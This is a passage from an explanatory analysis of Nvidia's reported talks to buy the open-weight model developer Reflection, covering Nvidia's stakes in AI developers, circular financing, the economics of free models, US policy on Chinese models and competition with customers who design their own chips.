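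Reflection's clearest advantage is performance. In its own tests, Beam easily beats Ultra with fewer than half as many active weights. Beam came out four months later, which explains some of the gap. Reflection's very large reinforcement learning run and its method of training a model to solve problems in fewer tokens may each explain more of it. Nvidia has published much of what makes Nemotron fast, so Reflection can already use those ideas, but some of Reflection's methods are private. Combining Reflection's training methods with Nemotron's more efficient layers could produce a better model than either company has now.

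Nvidia might also lose some help from its other partners if it bought Reflection. Mistral and Thinking Machines joined a coalition that included Reflection, and after a purchase they would be sharing data and expertise with the owner of a direct competitor.

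## Which other model developers has Nvidia financed, and on what terms?

Nvidia has invested in most of the large Western model developers, including closed ones that are among its biggest customers. Its largest known commitment to a developer is $30 billion for OpenAI, about 37 times what it invested in Reflection. Companies rarely publish each investor's share of a funding round. Investors can take years to pay a pledge of "up to" some amount, so the table separates money paid from money pledged, as of early December 2026.

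| Developer | Date | Paid | Pledged or discussed | Models | Linked compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | September 2025, February 2026 | Amount not published | $30 billion pledged (earlier plan: up to $100 billion) | Mostly closed | Plan for at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems |
| Anthropic | November 2025 | Part of the pledge | Up to $10 billion pledged; up to $10 billion more discussed in September 2026 | Closed | $30 billion of Microsoft cloud capacity, powered by Nvidia systems |
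| xAI (now part of SpaceX) | January 2026 | Amount not published | None known | Mostly closed | Reported plan for a separate company to buy Nvidia GPUs and rent them to xAI |
| Mistral | September 2026, after earlier rounds | Part of a €3 billion round | None known | Mostly open-weight | None known |
| Thinking Machines | 2025, March 2026 | Part of a $2 billion round, plus an unpublished sum | None known | Open-weight so far | At least 1 gigawatt of Nvidia systems |
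| Reflection | October 2025 | About $800 million | More discussed in October 2026 | Open-weight | No explicit requirement known |
| Cohere | August 2025 | Part of a $500 million round | None known | Mixed | None known |

The original OpenAI plan closely linked Nvidia's investment to chip orders. Nvidia was to pay the $100 billion in stages as OpenAI installed Nvidia systems, and it told shareholders in November 2025 that the partnership covered at least 10 gigawatts. Huang had estimated a few months earlier that Nvidia's products make up about $35 billion of the cost of a one-gigawatt data centre. On that estimate, the plan would have brought Nvidia about $350 billion in sales, three and a half times its investment. But the plan was only a letter of intent, and in February 2026 OpenAI announced a $110 billion funding round that included $30 billion from Nvidia. Huang said soon afterwards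 that the full $100 billion was unlikely.

Under Nvidia's deal with Anthropic, which also involves Microsoft, Anthropic agreed to buy computing capacity from Microsoft's cloud. Nvidia supplies systems to that cloud, so much of its income from the deal comes through Microsoft. Anthropic's February 2026 funding round included part of Nvidia's investment. In September, Nvidia was in talks to become an anchor investor in Anthropic's stock market listing, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia in talks to invest in Anthropic’s mega IPO, sources say* (2026). One source said Nvidia might invest up to $10 billion. Anthropic was due to set its share price on 18 November, according to Patience's *No Leather Jacket Required* (2026), published that day. Nvidia's next disclosure of its listed shareholdings, due in February 2027, should show how many Anthropic shares it held at the end of December.

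SpaceX took over xAI in February 2026, and Nvidia's xAI shares became SpaceX shares. Nvidia held 130.5 million of them at the end of September, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia’s Filing Shows 7.7 Million More SpaceX Shares* (2026). At the end of June, when it held slightly fewer, its stake was worth about $21 billion. Bloomberg reported in October 2025 that Nvidia planned to invest up to $2 billion in xAI's shares, so Nvidia must have invested more, made a very large gain, or both.

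The open-weight developers have raised much smaller sums. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Nvidia may put $10bn into Anthropic's IPO* that the possible new investment in Anthropic was bigger than Mistral's entire €3 billion round, which Nvidia had joined three days before the Anthropic talks became public. Thinking Machines raised its $2 billion in 2025, before releasing a product. It published the weights of its first model, Inkling, but may keep later ones closed, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model*. Cohere, a Canadian developer that sells mainly to businesses, publishes the weights of some models but has restricted their commercial use.

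### How do the stakes appear in Nvidia's accounts?

Nvidia's quarterly reports total its holdings by type and do not give an amount for each developer. Its $99 billion of holdings at the end of July consisted of $47.7 billion in listed companies, $47.9 billion in private ones and $3.3 billion in firms that finance AI infrastructure. The listed shares include a large stake in the chipmaker Intel.

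Nvidia records listed shares in its accounts at their current market price. It records private shares at the price it paid, then raises or lowers that value when someone pays a different price for comparable shares, usually in a new funding round. It also lowers the value if the startup appears to be in trouble. A struggling startup that raises no new money can therefore stay in the accounts at an old, high value until Nvidia decides to write it down.

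Nvidia's private holdings more than doubled between January and July 2026:

| Private shares, billions of US dollars | |
|---|---|
| Value on 25 January 2026 | 22.3 |
| Net additions | +31.0 |
| Increases in value | +7.5 |
| Transfers, mostly of companies that had listed their shares | –12.7 |
| Write-downs and other losses | –0.2 |
| Value on 26 July 2026 | 47.9 |

These figures suggest that Nvidia had not yet paid OpenAI the full $30 billion by July. If it had, only $1 billion of the net additions would be left for Anthropic, Thinking Machines and every other private company. The $25 billion that Nvidia had pledged to invest but not yet paid probably includes some of the OpenAI money. Nvidia expected to pay $18 billion of that by the end of January 2027, although the payments depend on conditions.

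Gains and losses on shares count towards net income but not revenue or operating profit. In the six months to July, about $20 billion of the $23.7 billion in gains was unrealized, meaning the shares had risen in value but Nvidia had not sold them. The gains fell from $15.9 billion in the quarter to April to $7.8 billion in the quarter to July and $1.8 billion in the quarter to October.

Nvidia kept buying shares in other companies, however, and spent $58.1 billion on them in the nine months to October, nearly 12 times as much as a year earlier (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Nvidia poured $58.1 billion into AI companies’ stock in 9 months*). About $15.7 billion of that came in the last three months of the period. Nvidia spent slightly more, $61.2 billion, on buying back its own shares over the same nine months.

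### What does PitchBook's $750 billion count?

Nvidia is involved in more than $750 billion of AI investments, financing deals and partnerships, not including Hugging Face, according to an estimate by the data company PitchBook that Axios reported in August. This is not the amount Nvidia has invested. If Nvidia puts $800 million into a $2 billion round, it is "involved" in a $2 billion deal, and it can be involved in a large partnership without investing anything.

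Nvidia's accounts show that at the end of July it held or had pledged to buy $124 billion of shares in other companies, about a sixth of PitchBook's figure. It had also agreed to guarantee up to $108.5 billion of other companies' payments, counting the Ohio deal it signed in August, and committed $56 billion to renting cloud capacity and data centres. Together these come to less than $290 billion, so at least $460 billion of PitchBook's total is other companies' money or business that Nvidia has not promised to pay for.

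Huang also enlisted Wall Street firms to raise more than $500 billion for AI infrastructure. That is outside money too, and some of it may already be in PitchBook's total, so adding the two figures could count it twice.

### A worked example of circular financing

In an example with invented numbers, Nvidia pays $1 billion for 10% of a startup with no revenue. The startup spends $600 million of the money on Nvidia's chips and the rest on staff, electricity and buildings.

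Nvidia has exchanged the $1 billion for shares that it records at the same value, so the investment does not reduce its profit. When Nvidia delivers the chips, it books $600 million of revenue. If the chips cost $150 million to make, it earns a profit of $450 million. A year later, new investors pay twice as much per share, so Nvidia values its stake at $2 billion and records a further gain of $1 billion, although it receives no cash.

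Then the startup fails and its shares become worthless. Nvidia has to write off the whole $2 billion.

| Millions of invented dollars | Nvidia's cash | Nvidia's profit before tax |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia buys the shares | –1,000 | 0 |
| Nvidia makes and sells the chips | +450 | +450 |
| New investors pay twice the price | 0 | +1,000 |
| The startup fails | 0 | –2,000 |
| Total | –550 | –550 |

The $600 million of revenue stays in the accounts because the startup paid for the chips. But the startup will never order more, and its creditors may sell the used chips to people who would otherwise have bought new ones. Until the startup failed, Nvidia's accounts showed a $1.45 billion profit from it, although it had brought Nvidia no net cash.

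An ordinary investor would have lost the full $1 billion. Nvidia lost $550 million because it made a $450 million profit on the chips, so it can afford to back startups that other investors consider too risky or too expensive. This advantage exists only if the investment caused the sale. If the startup could have raised the money elsewhere and would have bought the same chips, Nvidia would have made the $450 million without investing, and the investment cost it the full $1 billion.

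### How much demand does Nvidia pay for?

Critics argue that Nvidia's sales look stronger than they are because it helps its customers pay. James Kisner of Water Tower Research told Osmonbekov that a real cynic could say "these guys are just generating their own demand". He also considers Nvidia "double exposed", because a fall in AI spending would reduce both its chip sales and the value of its shares in AI companies.

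Nvidia's share purchases are too small to explain most of its sales. It spent $58.1 billion on shares in nine months, which equals about a fifth of its $293.6 billion revenue in that period. Less than a fifth of the revenue came from that money, because developers also pay for staff and buildings, and some of the money went to companies that are not customers or to shareholders who were selling.

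This comparison leaves out Nvidia's indirect support, which may matter more. An investment by Nvidia can attract other investors, as it did when Reflection's funding round doubled in size. Nvidia also makes agreements with smaller cloud companies, which buy its systems on the understanding that Nvidia will rent capacity from them. The cloud company may instead rent that capacity to other customers at a better price, and Nvidia's commitment shrinks as those customers use it. So Nvidia makes the sale immediately and pays later if too few other customers rent the capacity. The agreement should also make it easier for the cloud company to borrow.

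In October, these commitments stood at $32 billion, down from $36 billion in July, and Nvidia's guarantees had grown to $118 billion. Nobody outside Nvidia can tell how many chips it would have sold without this help. The large cloud companies, which account for about half of its revenue, have big, profitable businesses and would probably have bought most of their chips anyway. But a startup with hardly any revenue might well not have ordered any without Nvidia's money.

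### Do funded developers avoid other companies' chips?

The Wall Street Journal reported in March, in an article Parekh quotes, that some companies Nvidia had funded had in effect ruled out other chips, although no contract required it. A startup has good reasons to do so, because it needs help from Nvidia's engineers, early access to new chips and perhaps another investment the next year.

The largest developers have more freedom. OpenAI has designed its own chip, Jalapeno, which it claims outperforms Nvidia's hardware on some tasks, according to Axios. Anthropic uses Nvidia's chips but also those of Google and Amazon, which are both shareholders. Even Cohere, which is much smaller, offers its models on AMD's chips, but AMD had invested in it too. The Journal's finding therefore best fits developers with no powerful backer besides Nvidia.

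Thinking Machines reportedly signed a cloud deal worth billions of dollars with Google, which rents out Nvidia's chips as well as its own, so the deal is not evidence that Thinking Machines is moving away from Nvidia.

Nvidia's guarantee for the Ohio data centres, which came five months after the Journal's article, does include a written restriction. Nvidia says that in return the site will host only its AI systems, "subject to limited exceptions". The agreement covers 4.25 gigawatts, and Nvidia can choose to support another 3.8. OpenAI may still use any chips it likes elsewhere, but Nvidia has secured this site for up to 20 years without buying shares in exchange.

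### Are the returns large and the risk low?

Huang told CNBC in August that Nvidia's investments would produce "tremendous returns" and that "the risk is low". By the end of July, Nvidia's shares in private companies had gained $9.1 billion on paper since it bought them, while losses and write-downs came to $250 million.

But some of Nvidia's best investment results have little to do with model developers. Nvidia bought its Intel shares for $5 billion in 2025, and by the end of June 2026 they were worth about $30 billion, according to EconoTimes. That paper profit of $25 billion is larger than all the gains on shares that Nvidia reported for the six months to July. Intel was an excellent investment for Huang, but it is a chipmaker, so the gain is not evidence that financing Nvidia's own customers is profitable.

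Nvidia's investments did less well in the October quarter, when its shares in private companies lost about $1 billion in value and only gains on other shares kept the total positive. One quarter is weak evidence, especially since Nvidia updates the values of its private holdings irregularly. Patience also wrote in November that the smaller cloud companies Nvidia had helped finance were finding it harder to raise money. If they cannot find enough customers either, Nvidia may have to rent more of their capacity itself.

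Huang's claim about risk is reasonable if it refers only to the shares. Nvidia could lose all $99 billion of its July holdings and make up the loss with about four and a half months of profit at the October quarter's rate. But Kisner argues that profit would probably fall in the same crisis. The guarantees add a third danger, because Nvidia would have to pay if OpenAI defaulted on its Ohio leases, which is most likely when demand for AI is weak. That danger is some years away, since Nvidia expects the first phase of construction to finish in fiscal 2029. The guarantee also ends early if OpenAI earns a good enough credit rating.

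Nvidia has so far made these investments only during a boom, so there is no good evidence of how they would perform in a downturn. Kress seems likely to continue them, but somewhat more cautiously. She told analysts in November that Nvidia looks "very deeply" at customers before it helps finance their data centres, and she put more emphasis on supporting suppliers. Kisner expects "a little more conservatism" from her but no change of strategy.

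### How do the stakes in closed and open-weight developers differ?

Nvidia has committed far more money to closed developers than to open-weight ones. The latest rounds listed above for Mistral and Cohere, the 2025 round for Thinking Machines and Reflection's $2 billion round raised a combined $8 billion or so from all investors, which is less than Nvidia's pledge to Anthropic alone. Nvidia also invested an unpublished amount in Thinking Machines in March. That narrows the gap, but the amount would have to be very large to close it.

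A dollar buys Nvidia more influence at an open-weight developer than at OpenAI or Anthropic. Its $30 billion would give it about 3.5% of OpenAI at the valuation of the February round, whereas $800 million bought it 8% to 10% of Reflection. If it invested $10 billion in Anthropic's listing at the expected valuation of around $2 trillion, it would get another 0.5%. OpenAI and Anthropic also have other rich shareholders, some of which make competing chips and would resist if Nvidia tried to dictate which hardware the two companies use.

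Nvidia's main benefit from financing closed developers is probably the chip orders. A developer that needs several gigawatts of compute can bring Nvidia tens of billions of dollars in sales, even if Nvidia has no say in how the developer is run. The shares also give Nvidia some of the profit if the developer succeeds while buying fewer Nvidia chips.

The open-weight developers order less from Nvidia, but several have agreed to help with its own models through the Nemotron Coalition. OpenAI and Anthropic do nothing comparable. Nvidia could also realistically buy an open-weight developer. At the October quarter's rate of profit, the rest of Reflection would cost about five weeks of Nvidia's net income, while Anthropic at $2 trillion would cost more than seven years' worth.

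## Why would a chipmaker want to own developers of free models?

Nvidia has good reasons to want capable open-weight models, because people need chips to run them, but weaker reasons to own the companies that develop them. Commentators have suggested at least five motives for buying Reflection, but an investment or a supply contract would serve most of them almost as well.

### Who thinks that Nvidia wants to own models?

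The idea became popular within a day of the Financial Times' report. An unsigned newsletter article of 11 October, The Business Index's *Nvidia Is in Talks to Buy America's Answer to DeepSeek* (2026), opens with "The world's favourite shovel seller wants a piece of the gold mine." On the same day, the Chinese financial news service Cailian Press (2026), in *英伟达加码布局开放AI模型*, wrote that Nvidia still had no leading-edge model of its own. It cited unnamed people in the industry who thought Reflection could help fill that gap, and unnamed analysts who expected a purchase to strengthen Nvidia's combination of chips and models.

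The reported talks prompted both articles, and neither cites anyone at Nvidia saying that the company wants to own models. Three weeks earlier, Bordoloi (2026) had asked in *Coopetition* why Nvidia builds models that compete with its customers, so the idea doesn't depend entirely on Reflection. Still, it is an inference from Nvidia's deals and products.

The comparison with gold also fits Reflection poorly. A gold mine is valuable because its owner can keep other people out, but Reflection gives its model away. The comparison fits Anthropic or OpenAI better, since they charge for access to their models.

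Nvidia describes its models mainly as a way to sell its other products. When Nvidia (2026) announced its results for the quarter to April, Huang promoted its platform as one that "powers every frontier and open source model". In its annual filing of February 2026, Nvidia said it was releasing Nemotron and other open models more quickly "in support of market development".

Nvidia also wants to build one of the most capable open-weight models in the world, according to the technology site Gear Live, which cites the Wall Street Journal. This goal is compatible with selling chips, because a free model can increase chip sales only if people use it.

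### Do cheap models sell more chips?

Economists call two products complements if a lower price for one raises demand for the other. Cheap flights, for example, are good for hotels. By the same logic, a chipmaker should want models to be as cheap as possible.

Several people have applied this argument to Nvidia. Bill Wong, a researcher at Info-Tech Research Group, said that free models remove a cost, leaving companies with "more money for hardware", according to The Daily Upside's *Nvidia Underscores Support for Open-Source AI, a Boon for Hardware Spending*. Ellerbroek, the portfolio manager, told Axios that Nvidia could lower the prices of models and cloud computing by creating more competition, and that more of the profit would then go to chips. The Korean journalist Kwon (2026) mentions a similar analysis in *엔비디아, '딥시크 대항마' 리플렉션 AI 인수 협상* without naming its author. Nvidia evidently likes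 the argument, since it printed a remark by the consulting firm Bain that "open ecosystems drive hardware adoption" in *GTC26 San Jose Highlights*, a document about its March conference.

In an invented example, an engineering company has $10 million a year to spend on AI agents. It uses a closed model that costs $1 per task, so it can afford 10 million tasks. Of each dollar, the model's developer spends 40 cents on compute to carry out the task and 30 cents on compute to train its next model. The remaining 30 cents cover staff and profit. Half of the compute spending goes to Nvidia, and the rest pays for electricity, buildings and the cloud company's margin. Nvidia therefore gets 35 cents per task, or $3.5 million a year.

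The company then switches to a free model that is just as good. It spends $2 million on staff to run the model and the other $8 million on compute. At 40 cents per task, it can now afford 20 million tasks, and Nvidia gets $4 million.

| | Tasks, millions | Spending on compute, $ millions | Nvidia receives, $ millions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model | 10 | 7 | 3.5 |
| Free model, company spends its whole budget | 20 | 8 | 4.0 |
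| Free model, company needs no extra tasks | 10 | 4 | 2.0 |
| Free model that needs half the compute per task | 20 | 4 | 2.0 |
| Free model on another maker's chips | 20 | 8 | 0 |

Even in the best case, Nvidia gains only $0.5 million, because the closed model's developer was already spending most of its income on compute. Supporters of the complement argument tend to overlook that some of the money paid to OpenAI or Anthropic still reaches Nvidia, since both spend heavily on training. The gain would be much larger if the closed model's developer kept more of the money as profit or used chips from other makers.

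In the third row, the company has no use for more tasks, so it saves $4 million and Nvidia's income falls by $1.5 million. The fourth row is also a realistic danger, because Reflection promotes Beam as a model that needs less compute per task. Nvidia gains only if lower costs lead customers to use so much more AI that their total spending on chips rises.

So far, cheaper models have not reduced total demand for Nvidia's chips. Its shares fell by 17% in one day in January 2025, when investors worried that DeepSeek's efficient models would reduce the need for GPUs, but its quarterly revenue has roughly tripled since then. That growth is good evidence against the investors' fear, but it only weakly supports the complement argument, because much of it came from companies that build or host closed models.

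Nvidia itself has warned about the case in the last row. A customer who downloads the weights can run them on any chip with suitable software. Free models also mostly create demand for inference, where Nvidia faces more competition than in training. The Daily Upside puts Nvidia's share of the market for training chips at about 90%, whereas The Information put its share for inference at 74% in June 2026, up from 66% a year before.

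### Would open models bring Nvidia more customers?

Nvidia depends heavily on a few giant customers, and open models could help it reach others. When a bank uses Claude, Anthropic chooses the chips and the bank buys none. If the bank runs an open-weight model itself, it has to choose and pay for hardware. Hiner, in *Why Nvidia chose open models to reshape AI*, quotes Nvidia's Briski on the danger of a single winner: "then they decide all the rules". She was talking about the AI industry in general, but a supplier has reason not to want one dominant customer.

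Reflection's planned "AI factory" fits this aim well. *A powerful new model from startup Reflection is set to shake up* (Olson, 2026) describes it as a package in which an institution combines Reflection's models with its own data and computing power. Hedge funds and trading firms are already interested because they guard their data closely. Huang had promoted the same idea for years. Nvidia's investments also fit this aim, since Palazzolo reports that it has backed most of the new research companies that hope to compete with OpenAI and Anthropic.

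However, many of these new customers would still get their chips through the same giants. Most companies rent computing power, often from Amazon, Microsoft or Google, and Reflection itself rents from SpaceX. More people using Nvidia's chips might therefore not mean more companies buying them. Cloud companies decide what hardware to install, and they can offer their own chips at a lower price.

The potential new customers are also small. The compressed version of Beam runs on four GPUs. If a customer spent $200,000 on them, a round figure for illustration, Nvidia would need about 580,000 such customers to match its revenue from the October quarter. Large installations, such as the data centre planned with Shinsegae in South Korea, would each bring in far more, but few exist so far.

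Open-weight models have at times accounted for more than half of all usage on platforms that offer many models, Olson writes. But AI executives and analysts told Olson that these models make up only a small proportion of use by large companies, which account for most of the spending. Nvidia could reasonably see that small share as a chance to grow, but it could also mean that most large companies are happy to pay for a better closed model.

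### Are open models insurance against custom chips?

Several of Nvidia's biggest customers are designing their own AI chips. Forlini writes that Nvidia therefore sees open-weight models as a core source of future revenue, though she quotes nobody at Nvidia saying so. Google can afford to design a chip and rewrite its software for it, but a hospital or a carmaker can't. The more AI work organisations like these do for themselves, the less Nvidia loses when Google buys fewer GPUs.

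The Daily Upside adds that when customers switch to free models, the closed developers have less money for designing chips. This effect is probably small, because OpenAI and Anthropic can raise money from investors, and Google and Amazon could pay for their chip projects with profits from their other businesses.

In the example above, a closed developer that used only its own chips would earn Nvidia nothing, so the customer's switch to a free model on Nvidia's chips would be worth the full $4 million to Nvidia. Open models are therefore most useful to Nvidia in the situation it fears, when closed developers use their own chips instead. This makes the argument better than the simple claim that cheap models sell chips.

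But open weights also help the makers of custom chips. A company with a new chip needs good models to run on it, and it can download Beam for free, whereas it would need the developers' consent to get the weights of Claude or GPT. Amazon could offer Beam on its own chips without paying Reflection or Nvidia, and Nvidia couldn't prevent that by buying Reflection. The insurance works only if most people who run open models keep choosing Nvidia's hardware.

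### Does Nvidia fear Chinese models on Chinese chips?

The best open-weight models come from China, where the government wants developers to use Chinese chips. If DeepSeek or Z.ai tailored its models to Huawei's Ascend chips as closely as Nvidia tailors Nemotron to its own, the leading free models might run poorly on Nvidia's chips. Customers outside China might then buy Huawei's chips instead, in countries where Huawei can sell them.

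Nvidia warned in an earnings report that demand for its products could suffer if open-source models used competitors' chips, according to the Wall Street Journal article that Parekh quotes. The warning was still in Nvidia's quarterly report of August 2026. Companies list even unlikely risks in these filings, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning doesn't show how likely Nvidia thinks this is. It applies to AMD's and Google's chips as much as to Huawei's.

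The available evidence suggests that DeepSeek still depended on Nvidia in 2025, at least for training. DeepSeek says it trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, which Nvidia designed for China to comply with US export rules. In August 2025, the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had tried to train a later model on Huawei's Ascend chips, but ran into technical problems and went back to Nvidia's chips for training, using Huawei's for inference.

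DeepSeek was also making it easier to run its models on Chinese hardware. In the same month, it said V3.1 used a number format suited to the next generation of Chinese chips. When it released V3.2-Exp in September 2025, Huawei and Cambricon, another Chinese chipmaker, had software ready to run it on the first day. Z.ai's instructions for running GLM-5.3 on Ascend show that such support is no longer unusual. Nvidia could therefore lose much of the inference business from a Chinese model even if the developer trained it on Nvidia's GPUs.

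A strong American open model might persuade some customers to stay with Nvidia, but buying Reflection looks like a slow and uncertain way to get one. Beam is weaker than the best Chinese models, so a customer who wants the most capable free model will probably choose a Chinese one. Nvidia can defend its position more directly by making Chinese models run well on its chips, which their licences usually allow.

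Nvidia has defended Chinese models. In May 2025, it warned for the first time that US restrictions on the use of models such as DeepSeek and Qwen could hurt its business (Taipei Times, 2025). *As Washington panics about Chinese AI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Huang called Chinese open models such as Kimi "excellent" and opposed a ban on them. This position makes much more sense if Nvidia's main concern is selling chips to people who run free models, whoever developed them. If it mainly wanted its own models to win, it would have welcomed a ban, which would have removed the strongest competitors to Nemotron and Beam.

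### How does US policy favour American open models?

The US government has encouraged American open-weight models, including Reflection's, partly as an alternative to Chinese ones. Olson writes that banks and the Pentagon avoid even very capable Chinese models because of security concerns, so an American developer could win customers without beating Kimi or DeepSeek on tests.

In July 2026, the government was considering a much harsher policy towards the Chinese models. Reports that it had revived plans to ban them appeared four days before Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*. The first 25 signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Hugging Face and Reflection. They asked policymakers to:

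- give startups and researchers more access to computing power
- invest in shared datasets and testing tools
- avoid "premature restrictions" on open models
- treat distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's outputs, as a legitimate technique unless someone does it unlawfully

The letter doesn't mention China, but Semafor's *Tech leaders back open-source AI* (2026) describes it as an attempt to prevent restrictions on open models while the White House was deciding how to respond to Chinese ones. Semafor calls it Huang's letter, and Huang promoted it in his first post on X. But according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026), Microsoft organised the letter, which had 235 signatories by early August. It is therefore better evidence of what a large part of the industry wanted than of a plan by Nvidia.

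Google and OpenAI signed the letter within days, although most of their own models are closed, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). Anthropic did not. The letter has so many signatories that it is little help in deciding who should own open-weight developers. One of its arguments even favours Nvidia's competitors, because the signatories praise open weights for increasing competition in chips as well as models.

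The signatories admit that nobody can recall weights after their release and that altered versions are hard to trace. But they argue that defenders against cyberattacks need models as capable as the attackers', and that outside researchers can find flaws more easily in open models. Both points have some force, but they apply mainly after a model is public, so they are weaker arguments against checking it before release.

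In August, the White House exempted American open-weight models from pre-release security reviews. On safety grounds alone, there might be more reason to review open models than closed ones, because a developer can still fix or withdraw a closed model after release. The exemption is easier to defend for a model like Beam, which is well behind the best closed models, than it would be for an open model that matched them.

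Nvidia benefits from the exemption because developers can release American open models as soon as they are ready. Government support may also bring orders, and Nvidia has an interest in good relations with an administration that decides where it may sell its chips. But Nvidia already gets these benefits from Nemotron, its own family of American open-weight models. Owning Reflection would add little, and the government could change its policy long before the model after next comes out.

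### What would ownership add?

Nvidia can already serve most of these aims without buying a developer. It owns a minority stake in Reflection, its engineers helped set up Reflection's training cluster, and Reflection belongs to the Nemotron Coalition. Reflection also trained Beam on Nvidia's chips, though no known contract required it to. Buying Reflection at its last valuation would cost about $25 billion more, so it would have to bring Nvidia something that this arrangement doesn't.

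**Control over releases** is the best argument for ownership. Nvidia would like good free models to appear regularly and to work on its newest chips from the first day, but independent developers may have other priorities. Beam came out more than half a year later than Reflection had first planned. Developers can also stop publishing weights. Meta released open models for years but had turned to closed ones by March 2026, as Parekh noted, before publishing weights again in October. Reflection could also stop if it couldn't earn enough from a free model, but an owner could make sure it continued.

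However, owning a developer can't speed up training, and Nvidia could instead offer money or chips in return for promises about future releases. It also fully controls when it publishes Nemotron. For $25 billion, it could pay for a great deal of extra work on its own models.

Ownership would also let Nvidia sell chips and models as a single package and keep all the income. The package could appeal to a government or bank that wants one supplier responsible for the whole system. But the revenue sharing that Laskin has mentioned to investors would achieve much the same thing by contract.

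**Rescue** is a more urgent reason, because Reflection's contracts with SpaceX and Nebius cost about $174 million a month and its known revenue is tiny. If it ran out of money, Nvidia would lose a stake worth $2 billion or more on paper, and the US would lose one of its few serious open-weight developers. But Nvidia could rescue Reflection without buying it. Paying its entire bill under both contracts, about $7.3 billion through 2029, would cost less than a third as much as buying out the other shareholders.

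If Nvidia rescued Reflection by investing in it, Nvidia would have to share the benefits with the other shareholders, who might leave Nvidia to pay for everything. The whole company would probably be cheaper if it were close to running out of money. Nvidia would then have a better reason to buy it than it has at $27.5 billion, so it has some reason to wait.

Nvidia would probably value Reflection most for its **staff**, whose skills are scarce, and its deal with Poolside shows how much it will pay for such people. According to The Next Web's *Nvidia pays Poolside $6bn to license its model factory*, a letter from Poolside to its investors confirms the $6 billion licence and the $1 billion investment. The non-exclusive licence covers the software Poolside used to build its models. Nvidia is offering jobs to 109 of Poolside's staff, but the three founders are staying.

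If the whole $6 billion in the Poolside deal were for the staff, it would come to about $55 million per person. Some of it pays for the software, but the amount per person is still very high. Even so, $55 million is less than half of the roughly $120 million per employee that Reflection would cost at its last valuation. Nvidia has used similar structures for Groq and for the networking chip maker Enfabrica, a $900 million deal, according to Gear Live. The need for engineers is therefore a strong argument for some kind of deal with Reflection but a weak one for buying the whole company. The Poolside deal may also have made that need less urgent, since Nvidia will have 109 more people who know how to build models if they all accept.

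**Keeping rivals out** is the weakest of the four reasons. AMD, Google or another AI chipmaker could buy Reflection and prepare its next model for their own hardware first. Nvidia's stake of 7% to 10% would not normally let it block a sale, but when it next invests, it could ask for the right to match any offer. No other bidder for Reflection has come forward publicly.

Even if a rival bought Reflection, the danger to Nvidia would be limited. Beam would remain free, and a new owner that wanted many people to use the next model would still have to support Nvidia's chips, because most potential users have them. Reflection is also easier to replace than Hugging Face, which has no close substitute. A rival that failed to buy Reflection could finance one of several other American open-weight developers.

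## Does Nvidia now compete with the customers that buy its chips?

Nvidia competes to some extent with all of its largest customers, because they develop AI models and Nvidia gives its own away. The threat to them has been mild so far, since Nvidia's Nemotron is well behind their best models. The customers' own chips are a more serious threat to Nvidia. Even the purchase of Hugging Face is mainly a defence of Nvidia's chip business, as van Rooyen (2026) argues in *Nvidia's best customers are becoming its biggest threat*. Buying Reflection would make Nvidia a stronger competitor by giving it a better model. This would affect Amazon and Meta most, because they also publish open-weight models for coding and agents.

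### Where would Reflection meet each customer?

By Ellerbroek's estimate, about 70% of Nvidia's revenue ultimately comes from these seven companies:

| Customer | Models | Own AI chip | Main overlap with Reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Open-weight Ergo, closed Nova | Trainium | Cheap open-weight coding models |
| Meta | Open-weight Muse Spark Open, some closed models | MTIA | Open-weight models for agents |
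| Google | Closed Gemini, open-weight Gemma | TPU | Low-cost coding models |
| Microsoft | MAI-Thinking-1, plus OpenAI's models | Maia | AI software for companies |
| OpenAI | Mostly closed GPT models | Jalapeño | Coding agents |
| Anthropic | Closed Claude models | None named | Coding agents |
| SpaceX | Mostly closed Grok models | None named | Coding agents |

Axios and Forlini together name the five customers that have their own chips. They don't mention Anthropic or SpaceX in this context, but either company may have a chip project.

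Amazon is the closest match. It released Ergo on 1 December 2026 as an American alternative to Chinese open models, which is also how Reflection presents Beam. On Amazon's own coding test, Ergo passed 65% of tasks and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 85%, but Ergo cost a tenth as much, according to The Rundown AI's article *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights*. Sebastian Raschka's December analysis, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, ranks Ergo as the best American open-weight model. Amazon can also make money from a free model by renting out the computers that run it, including some that use Amazon's own chips.

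Meta's Muse Spark Open is larger than Beam, with 816 billion weights, of which 42 billion are active. Marshall calculates that it uses about 1.8 times as much compute per token as Beam. Four hosting companies were selling access to Meta's model on its first day. Reflection's advantage is its looser licence, which matters most to large cloud companies. Meta earns nearly all its money from advertising, so losing some users of a free model to Reflection would not cost it much.

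Microsoft bought chips from Nvidia and adopted one of its techniques to build a model that competes with Nvidia's Nemotron. Microsoft AI's technical report, *MAI-Thinking-1*, describes a model with about a trillion weights, 35 billion of them active. Microsoft trained it from scratch on about 8,000 of Nvidia's GB200 GPUs, without copying other developers' models. The model uses Nvidia's LatentMoE technique, but halves the list of numbers representing each token, while Nvidia cuts it to a quarter.

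OpenAI and Anthropic have much stronger models than Beam, so they would compete with Reflection mainly where price or privacy matters more than ability, for example at a bank that wants to run a coding agent on its own servers. Reflection's agreement with the US military could also lead Nvidia to bid against its customers for government work.

Google and SpaceX compete with Reflection but also supply it. While training Beam, Reflection rented up to 883,006 virtual processors from Google and Amazon. If Nvidia used Reflection to compete aggressively with Grok, SpaceX could end Reflection's GPU contract, which would hurt Reflection far more than Reflection could hurt Grok.

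### How good are the customers' chips?

OpenAI's Jalapeño is the clearest recent sign that a customer can design a competitive chip. OpenAI unveiled the inference-only chip in June 2026 with Broadcom, which helps other companies develop processors. OpenAI took about 16 months to go from hiring the first team members to sending the finished design to the factory, according to *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026), an article from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis.

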